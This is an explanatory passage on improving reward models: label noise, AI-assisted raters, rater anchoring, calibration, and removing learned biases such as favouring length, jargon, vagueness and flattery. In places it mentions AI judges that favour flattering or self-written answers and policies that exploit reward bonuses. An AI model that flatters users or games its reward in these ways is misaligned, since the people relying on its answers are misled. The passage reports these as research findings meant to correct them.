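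Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on Skywork, a public preference dataset, using a small Llama model and training only the layer that produces the score. They kept 1% to 10% of the original labels as trusted labels and simulated cheap labels for the rest by reversing 5% to 20% of them at random. With 1% trusted labels and 20% reversals, the model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of new pairs, compared with 70% for the earlier correction and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

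Randomly reversed labels are easier to handle than a bias that raters share. In a more realistic test, the less trusted labels came from other reward models, whose mistakes could follow a pattern, such as favoring a certain length or format. The trusted labels made up 5% of the data.

| Cheap labels' agreement with the trusted ones | Trusted labels only | Both pooled, no correction | Earlier correction | ABC-Align |
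|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling cheap and trusted labels without a correction helped when the cheap labels were good and did harm when they were poor. ABC-Align gave the best result in every row. In the bottom row, accuracy rose by 5 points even though the cheap labels came from an untrained model and agreed with the trusted ones no more often than chance. Those labels can't have supplied useful information about preferences, so something else in the training must have helped, and it may account for part of the gain in the other rows.

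The experiments also don't show that the method works with experts and ordinary raters. None of the cheap labels came from people, and not all of the trusted labels did either, since Wang and colleagues note that Skywork combines datasets labelled by humans and by AI. A developer who wants to try the method with experts should set aside some expert-labelled pairs for testing, because a reward model that had stopped copying ordinary raters' mistakes would appear less accurate on a test set labelled by those raters.

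## Checking raters' judgements with AI assistance

Experts can review only a small share of raters' judgements, but an AI system can check all of them. Before a rater chooses between answers, the AI can point out errors in them or look up evidence. Afterwards, it can flag a label that looks wrong for a second review, or estimate how likely it is that a known bias influenced the choice. These checks help only if the AI's mistakes differ from the rater's and the rater doesn't just copy the AI.

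### OpenAI's critic model

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. It quotes part of an answer and comments on what is wrong with it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors created the training examples. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, explained each one as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.

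McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own bugs. The 63% figure is more relevant to ordinary work, although it covers only bugs that a rater had already caught.

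CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some of them, wrote more thorough reviews than unaided contractors did. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels from aided raters, so it's unclear how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch another real bug.

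The researchers also used the critic to look for mistakes in existing labels. They ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

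The gap between 24% and 6% may exist because the critic picked out the worse answers or because its comments changed the reviewers' minds. A developer could test this by having some reviewers judge the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If those reviewers marked down only 6%, the reviewers who saw the critiques must have either noticed errors that people otherwise miss or been persuaded of errors that weren't there. An expert would have to find out which.

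OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer as part of two of its Codex models. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, letting the reviewer read the whole repository and run the code made it catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. It now reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. Trębacz reported in a talk that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). That figure measures whether developers like the comments. She also warned that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

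### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which kinds of help avoid this. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, as did an AI fact-checker with a search engine. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority of several raters.

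The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table compares their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences with that of unaided raters.

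| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change | Better |
| The above, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | Much better | Worse | No clear change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

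Selected quotations raised raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters could use them even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The AI's verdict helped more than the quotations when it was right, but it misled raters when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit.

In a further round, combining confident AI verdicts with judgements from raters who saw quotations reached 91.3%. But Jain and colleagues let people from the earlier rounds take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain. In the final round, combining confident AI verdicts with judgements from practised but unaided raters reached 90.3%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who introduces AI assistance for new raters should check later whether it still helps.

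### How *Skywork-Reward-V2* divides the work

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used both people and AI models to clean up a much larger dataset. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People judged only a small part of the data, and their labels guided the AI models that judged the rest.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial it is, and what a good answer needs | AI models, with human corrections on the pairs that people label |
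| Label a trusted set of pairs | People, with search engines and AI tools |
| Find the kinds of pairs that the reward model gets wrong | The reward model, tested on the trusted set |
| Label more pairs of those kinds for training | Several AI models, which see similar pairs from the trusted set |
| Filter and relabel the remaining tens of millions of pairs | Reward models and AI models, without people |

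The team repeated the first four tasks in a cycle eight times to produce about a million pairs. The cycle concentrated on the reward model's weak points. The system retrieved three similar pairs for labelling if the model gave the correct choice in a trusted pair only a 70% probability, and eight if the model made the wrong choice.

In the last task, pairs kept their existing labels when the reward model's preferences matched those labels. AI models gave new verdicts on most of the other pairs. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

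The human raters had to use a search engine to check facts, and an AI model to run any code. They could also ask chatbots for help, which OpenAI's contractors are forbidden to do, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this assistance contributed. The first column below shows what the raters could use. The second shows how a reward model trained with their labels scored, on average, on benchmarks that test whether it picks the better answer. The third shows the change from the starting model's score.

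| Help for the human raters | Reward model's average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model, no new labels) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The scores measure the reward model, so they show only indirectly whether the labels improved. Raters also used each kind of help on a different set of pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the small gains in the middle rows could be due to the choice of pairs. The gain of 2.1 points from adding the tools is harder to explain that way. But the raters received search engines and chatbots together, and the table doesn't show whether they found better evidence or adopted the chatbots' opinions.

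In a separate comparison, filtering by AI models alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, while human labelling improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar pairs with human labels added 0.9 points to their gain. Both comparisons cover only the first of the eight rounds. They support using AI to help raters and to extend their judgements to more pairs, but not replacing raters with the AI models Liu and colleagues used.

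### Giving less weight to biased judgements

An AI system can also correct labels without showing the rater anything. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced a rater's choice. They use it to set β, the "rationality parameter" of the Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the score gap as trust does in Hosseini and colleagues' formula. Each judgement gets its own β:

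β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Reward models normally use a β of 1 for every judgement. Here, β falls towards 0 as D rises above the threshold θ, and k controls how sharply it falls. Unlike trust, β can't become negative, so the method never reverses a label.

Suppose a user says that a coin has landed heads five times in a row and asks what will come next. One answer says that tails is due, and the other says that the chances are still even. A rater picks "tails is due", which is the gambler's fallacy, and the language model puts the probability of bias at 0.8. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10 (both invented for this example), β is 1/(1 + e³), or 0.05. The reward model currently scores the chosen answer 1 point lower than the other:

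| | β | Loss | Pressure to raise the chosen answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Adjusted training | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The last column shows how fast the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises. The adjustment makes this rate about 30 times smaller, so the label has almost no effect. If another rater picks the correct answer and the language model puts D at 0.2, that choice gets a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully.

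Suppose three raters choose "tails is due" and one chooses the correct answer. Standard training would score the mistaken answer 1.10 higher. With the adjusted values of β, the correct answer scores about 2.6 higher instead. In effect, the language model's input has outweighed the majority's choice, and the score gap no longer matches the share of people who prefer each answer.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions written to trigger cognitive biases. On the larger of their two datasets, they made three in four labels favor the biased answer. A language model trained with a fixed β answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted values and 42.4% for the model before this training.

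The researchers assigned these labels themselves instead of collecting them from real raters, and deliberately made most of them wrong, so the improvement depended on the language model's ability to recognize biased answers. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases it recognized best, and by 1 point or less on the four it could barely recognize. The main comparisons were with fixed and random values of β. Training another reward model on the language model's own choices would be more informative, because it would show whether the assigned labels had added anything.

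The method also needed questions with known answers to set θ and k. Such questions exist for the gambler's fallacy, but not for matters of taste. A language model might treat a preference for a comforting reply as an emotional bias when the rater wanted comfort. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have established that people choose less rationally.

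### Raters who adopt the AI's suggestion

Raters may anchor on an AI's suggestion, as they may on the first answer they read. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (ACL 2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how strongly this affects crowdworkers. They had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some without help and others with labels suggested by an AI model.

Five people judged each of 200 quotes about health and vaccines, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, these majority labels had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's own labels stayed the same, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. A developer who tests an AI judge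 on labels the judge helped to produce will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

The suggestions also changed which labels raters chose. Majorities of unaided raters found four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while majorities of raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. Raters failed the comprehension checks about as often with help as without it, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Some suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that unaided raters had overlooked. The experiment had no independent record of the right labels, so it can't show whether the suggestions made the results worse.

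Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts gave the same labels as an AI model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. Neither study asked raters to choose between two answers, so the effect on preference pairs may be larger or smaller.

Assistance also doesn't always save time. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers were no faster with suggestions, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI suggestions cut the time experts spent on one part of an information-extraction task by 25%.

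The design of the task affects how often people correct the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting one. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. A developer can make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it and include sceptics among the raters.

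### AI checks that aren't independent

AI judges have their own biases, which may differ between datasets. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes respond to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of its citations. It recommends giving the judges access to the cited documents, since people can look these up.

A model may also favor answers it wrote itself. *ACT as Human* (2025) found that criticism from a different model worked better than self-criticism, and suggests this preference as a possible reason. OpenAI's code reviewer could have the same problem because, as Trębacz explains, it is part of the same Codex model as the code generator. If that model misunderstands how a library works, it may write a bug and then approve it. Running the code is a more independent check, because the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

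If raters and an AI judge make the same mistakes, the labels can look better than they are. Suppose each chooses the wrong answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs, and someone reviews every pair on which they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 40 pairs, so the review will cover about 320 pairs and can correct about 160 of the raters' 200 mistakes. If both are wrong on 100 pairs, the review will cover only 200 pairs and can correct only 100 of the raters' mistakes. The developer will see fewer disagreements and may conclude that the raters have become more accurate.

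Liu and colleagues combined verdicts from several AI models to limit the influence of any one model's peculiarities. This helps less if the models learned the same biases from similar data. The experts' random check of undisputed pairs should therefore include pairs on which the AI and the rater agree.

### Testing for anchoring

To measure anchoring, a developer can hide the AI's output from raters on a random share of the items. The AI still judges those items, so the developer can compare how often raters agree with it when they see its output and when they don't. Suppose raters make 10,000 judgements, 1,000 of them without seeing the output, and agree with the AI 83% of the time when they see it and 65% when they don't. The difference of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3 points.

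Assistance has clearly changed the raters' choices, but the AI may have corrected mistakes or caused them. To find out, experts who haven't seen the AI's output judge 500 aided items and 500 unaided ones. In this invented example, the AI is right on 80% of them:

| Share of correct judgements | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI is right | 75% | 90% |
| Where the AI is wrong | 75% | 45% |
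| All items | 75% | 81% |
| Majority of five raters, all items | 90% | 87% |

Assistance makes each rater more accurate on average, but less accurate where the AI is wrong. The last row, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of a majority vote when five people judge every item. The majority is less accurate with assistance, even though each rater is more accurate, because voting removes fewer mistakes when raters share them with the AI. This assistance would therefore help a developer with one rater per pair but hurt one with five.

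Raters who switch between aided and unaided items may carry habits they picked up from the AI into the unaided items. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this by putting each person in only one group, and a developer can do the same by keeping some randomly chosen raters permanently unaided.

Another option is to record each rater's choice before and after they see the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, used this method for numerical estimates:

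relative shift = |final − first| / (|final − AI's estimate| + |final − first|)

If a person first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 45%, the shift is 15/(5 + 15), or 0.75. For preference pairs, the developer can count how often raters switch to the AI's choice, and how often the choice they abandoned was right. Committing to a first choice may make raters less willing to change it, so the result can understate how much the AI would influence people who see its output from the start.

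## Calibrating the reward model and removing learned biases

Even when trained on the best labels a developer can get, a reward model can predict the wrong probabilities, for example that 90% of people will prefer an answer when only 72% do. It can also turn a weak tendency in its labels into a strong rule, such as scoring nearly every list above the same text written as a paragraph. Rescaling the scores corrects the probabilities but leaves the answers in the same order, so to remove a learned bias, the developer has to change the training data, the loss, the scores of particular answers or the model's internal workings.

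### Measuring the calibration error

The calibration check described earlier compares predicted and observed shares in groups of pairs kept out of training. New raters should judge these pairs, because the model may have learned the habits of the old ones. The expected calibration error turns the comparison into one number, the average difference between the two shares, weighted by the size of the groups:

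calibration error = sum over groups of (pairs in the group / all pairs) × |predicted share − observed share|

In this invented example, new raters judged 2,000 pairs, which fall into four groups of 500:

| Predicted share for the higher-scored answer | Observed share | Difference | Prediction after dividing all scores by 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 54% |
| 70% | 58% | 12 points | 59% |
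| 80% | 65% | 15 points | 65% |
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 72% |

The correction reduces the calibration error from 12.5 points to about 0.6. The remaining 0.6 points are not evidence of miscalibration, because chance differences in either direction count as error. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 1.5 points with 500 pairs in each group, and nearly 5 points with 50.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. If a developer calculated every prediction for that answer, the observed share would be 100% in every group. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, avoids this by counting each pair in both directions, so that a 90% prediction for A is also a 10% prediction for B. A developer can also avoid it by always calculating the prediction for the higher-scored answer, as in the table.

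The calibration error is also zero in the earlier example, where the group's average matches the predicted 70% but half the pairs split 90/10 and half split 50/50. When several raters have judged each pair, the developer can instead average the squared difference between the prediction and each pair's vote share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses this measure, called the Brier score. In the example it would be 0.04, which corresponds to a typical miss of 20 percentage points. With 25 raters per pair, chance variation in the votes would add less than 0.01 to the score.

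Published calibration errors are often modest. Most of the evidence comes from RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and its successor RewardBench 2, which mostly offers four answers. *RewardUQ* found errors below 10 points on RewardBench, with smaller models slightly overconfident in their high-confidence predictions. But the researchers chose their training settings partly for low calibration error on other data, so models trained without this step may be less well calibrated.

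*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that the better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be more accurate, though not always. The link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small mistake can ruin an otherwise good answer. Both benchmarks record which answer is best, not how many people prefer it, so they can show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but not whether it matches how opinion is split, for example 70/30.

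### Refitting the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature. A prediction of 90% corresponds to a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and an observed share of 72% to a gap of log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. The temperature that turns one into the other is:

temperature = 2.20 / 0.94 = 2.3

Developers look for the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on the calibration pairs, then test it on other pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fitted temperatures on 11,026 pairs and tested them on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

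Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed share for its group, so every 90% in the example becomes 72%. It works even when no single temperature fits all the groups. However, all pairs in a group get the same probability, and with few pairs, chance can put the groups in the wrong order. Isotonic regression corrects the order by merging neighbouring groups that are out of order. If the 60% group came out at 57% and an equally large 70% group at 55%, both would get 56%. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes all three methods for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

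If the scores will train a policy, an important advantage of temperature scaling is that it keeps a score for each answer. Binning and isotonic regression on pairs produce a probability for each pair instead, and there may be no set of scores that matches all of these probabilities. Suppose answer A leads B by 1 point, B leads C by 1 point, and the refitted curve shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.5 and a gap of 2 to 0.8. The two smaller gaps add up to 1.0, but the curve puts A only 0.8 ahead of C, so no three scores can match all three gaps.

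Temperature scaling can't remove a bias. Suppose a padded, wrong answer scores 3.0 and a short, correct one scores 2.0. Dividing both scores by a temperature of 2.3 gives 1.30 and 0.87. The predicted preference for the wrong answer falls from 73% to 61%, but the wrong answer still scores higher.

A single temperature can also hide errors that depend on the subject. Suppose predictions of 80% come true 90% of the time for coding questions and 70% of the time for fiction. With equal numbers of each, 80% come true overall, so the model looks calibrated. Separate temperatures of 0.63 for coding and 1.6 for fiction would correct both errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the right correction varies between prompts and goes out of date as the policy improves, so developers need to refit it on the current policy's answers.

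### Where the scale of the scores matters

**Thresholds.** Suppose a developer uses the reward model's prediction as the label whenever its predicted probability is at least 90%, and sends all other pairs to raters. The developer expects raters to disagree with 10% of the labels just above the threshold, but with the model in the example they would disagree with 28%. After temperature scaling, a pair reaches the threshold only if its original score gap is at least about 5.1, instead of 2.2.

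A threshold for single answers, such as "show only answers that score above 3", is harder to justify, because only differences between scores are meaningful. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to some of the training data to give scores an absolute meaning. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it doesn't determine which score separates acceptable answers from bad ones.

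*InfAlign* (2024) examined 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank also varied by prompt. The paper calls this miscalibration too, although here the term concerns an answer's rank among other answers, not the share of people who prefer it.

**Combining rewards.** When a developer adds the scores from a helpfulness model and a safety model, calibration can change which answer wins, even if each model still ranks the answers the same way. Suppose answer A leads by 2.2 on helpfulness and trails by 1.2 on safety, so it wins by 1.0. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and calibration reduces A's helpfulness lead to 0.96, A loses by 0.24. The developer must still decide how much safety should count, because even calibrated scores measure preference rather than harm.

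**The penalty for drifting from the starting model.** *RewardUQ* gives the standard formula that links rewards to the policy that best balances them against this penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies:

odds of writing A instead of B = starting odds × e^(score gap / penalty strength)

With a gap of 2.2 and a penalty strength of 0.5, training multiplies the odds by 81. With the corrected gap of 0.96, it multiplies them by about 7. A developer who has tuned the penalty by looking at the policy's answers has unknowingly corrected for the wrong scale. The wrong scale causes a problem when the developer switches to a new reward model and keeps the old penalty.

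### Five features that reward models favor

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how people and reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they started with answers to 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions formed a matched pair, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

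Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. Screened workers from Prolific judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions concerned research on language processing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They call this the miscalibration rate, but it measures accuracy, so temperature scaling would not change it.

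The conflict rate varied widely around the average, from about 13% for lists to 41% for agreement and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Reward models chose the longer version on 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon on 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. If the models' choices about jargon had been unrelated to people's, the two would have conflicted on about 48% of pairs, so the models seem to have learned nothing about when people want technical terms.

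The models didn't overrate two features, lists and flattery. They chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges did worse on flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so people overall mildly disliked features that the models rewarded.

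The human judgments are noisy. The published agreement rates imply that all three people made the same choice on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but on only 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, though the option of a tie lowers that figure here. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with such unstable majorities on the length pairs. The vagueness majorities are more stable, but they come from researchers who knew what they were testing.

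The rewriting also sometimes changed more than the intended attribute. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so the longer version also has more information and jargon.

#### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs for the source of these preferences. When only one answer contained a list, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. For jargon, the share was 54.4% and the gap 0.18.

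A mild preference among raters can become a strict rule even when the reward model's scores are accurate. Suppose a reward model learns that formatting an answer as a list adds 0.64 to its score. When two answers differ only in this way, the model correctly predicts that 65.5% of people will choose the list. But a developer who picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the list every time. A policy can also exploit the bonus by turning paragraphs into lists wherever this doesn't lower the rest of the score.

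The scores themselves can also exaggerate how much a feature matters to raters. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate answer, which is the one with the list in 65.5% of pairs. A reward model that can't judge accuracy will predict their choices better than chance by favoring lists, so it learns to reward lists even though the raters were choosing for accuracy. A model that can judge accuracy doesn't need lists as a cue.

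Bharadwaj and colleagues counted only which version won, so their rates can't separate these two explanations. Comparing the average score gap on matched pairs with the expected 0.64 would help distinguish them.

The study also doesn't establish that the imbalance in the labels caused the models' preferences. All four models learned from the same dataset, and the researchers didn't train another on a balanced version of it. The language models they were built on may already have favored some of the features. For length, there may be no imbalance, because length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new human votes, which went against longer answers, yet the reward models favored longer answers. Skywork also includes labels from AI models, so any imbalance might not come from people.

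### Training on counterexamples

To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, adding some ordinary examples for lists and jargon.

The average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Average skew, the paper's term for the difference between how often models and people chose the version with the feature, fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the results in percentage points.

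| Feature | Change in how often the model chose it | Change in conflict with people | 95% range for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For lists and agreement, the conflict may have grown because the models hadn't favored these features more than people did in the first place. Every counterexample has the feature in the rejected answer, so training teaches the model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. A developer who wants a neutral model could add the feature to the chosen answer equally often, or label the two versions of one answer as a tie.

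Training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The models chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs and the version with jargon in just over 23%, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. But GPT-4o had produced both the counterexamples and the test pairs with similar instructions, so the models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's kind of jargon or vagueness. The training might work less well on text from people or other models.

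### What other repairs require

Several other methods can change the order of the answers, but each requires the developer to find something out beforehand. They can also remove a feature that people value.

| Repair | What the developer must know | What it may remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Which features the model favors more than people do | The feature in cases where people want it |
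| Subtracting the effect of length | How much of the effect is bias | Credit for useful information |
| A separate output for length | Which features to separate | Qualities that usually come with length |
| A loss that allows for wrong labels | How many labels are wrong | Choices that only a minority makes |
| A loss with a margin | How clear each preference is | The match between score gaps and vote shares |
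| Editing the internal representation | Examples that differ only in the feature | Useful information stored with the feature |

### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to estimate how scores rise with length and subtract the trend. Suppose scores rise by 0.2 for every 100 words. Answer A has 300 words and scores 2.0, and answer B has 100 words and scores 1.8. Subtracting the whole trend gives A 1.4 and B 1.6, so B now ranks above A.

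However, longer answers may score higher partly because they contain more information. If matched pairs show that padding alone adds only 0.08 per 100 words, A should get 1.76 and B 1.72, so A ranks higher after all. The padding audit described earlier can supply this figure, which can't be derived from the overall relation between length and score.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects reward models for length bias after training, without new labels. Even a simple length penalty noticeably improved the models' results on RewardBench, and more flexible corrections helped nearly all of them. This is good evidence that many of these models overrewarded length, but not that the correction is the right size for a particular model or task.

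Developers can also separate length from the rest of the reward during training, as in ODIN, a 2024 method that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite. The reward model gets two outputs, which together have to predict the raters' choices. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and the developers then discard the length output. If thorough answers are usually long, though, discarding that output also removes some of the reward for thoroughness.

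*Preference learning in shades of gray* instead gives the model length, toxicity, signs of a refusal and similarity to the prompt as explicit inputs. This raised its score for distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The inputs were added to improve prediction, which doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Single features had weak effects, but their interactions mattered, so deleting the direct term for length wouldn't remove its influence. The model could also still infer length from the text.

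### Losses for wrong labels and near-ties

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can adjust the loss to allow for them. One way is to use Hosseini and colleagues' formula for a rater who sometimes reverses a choice by mistake, with one error rate for the whole dataset. This adjustment limits the damage from labels that strongly contradict the model. The table shows how strongly one label pulls up the score of the chosen answer when the error rate is 10%.

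| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Pull, standard loss | Pull, allowing for 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

When the model scores the rejected answer 4 points higher than the chosen one, the adjusted loss treats the label as a probable mistake. This is useful if the rater clicked the wrong button, but harmful if an expert noticed something the model missed.

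The adjusted loss also makes a shared bias slightly worse. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a padded answer because of its length. The standard loss gives that answer a lead of 0.85. The adjusted loss treats the 70% as a larger majority obscured by rater mistakes, so it increases the lead to 1.10.

Near-ties raise a different problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent two equally good answers as a tie, and lists a required minimum gap, or margin, among the remedies for the model's limitations. The loss becomes:

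loss = log(1 + e^(−(Δ − margin))), where Δ = score of chosen − score of rejected

If the chosen answer's score leads by 1 and the margin is also 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal scores with no margin. The developer can set a margin of 1 for pairs that raters marked "much better" and 0 for pairs they marked "slightly better". The model then learns larger score gaps for clear winners than for narrow ones, but the gaps no longer match vote shares, so the developer needs to refit them.

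When raters haven't recorded the strength of their preferences, the reward model can estimate the margin itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that play fictional characters. Its reward model also predicts text, and the margin is large when the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. If the two answers' reward scores are equal, a margin of +1 raises the strength of the label's effect on training from 0.50 to 0.73, and a margin of −2 lowers it to 0.12.

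Fang and colleagues report that their full method ranked preferences 13% better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The full method also added automatically selected training data, so the margin may explain only part of the gain. The method gives more influence to labels that match the model's own preferences, which is risky when the labels are meant to correct those preferences. The published formula also adds up the improbability of every word, so a long rejected answer increases the margin and a long chosen answer reduces it. Unless the developer averages over words, the margin could introduce a bias towards short answers.

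### Editing the model's internal representation

Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a bias in these numbers and remove it without retraining the model:

1. Collect examples with and without the feature, such as verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same questions.
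2. Average the numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that represents the feature.
3. For every new answer, remove the part of its numbers that lies along this direction, then calculate the score.

If an answer scores 4.0 and 1.0 of that comes from the direction for length, the edited model gives it 3.0.

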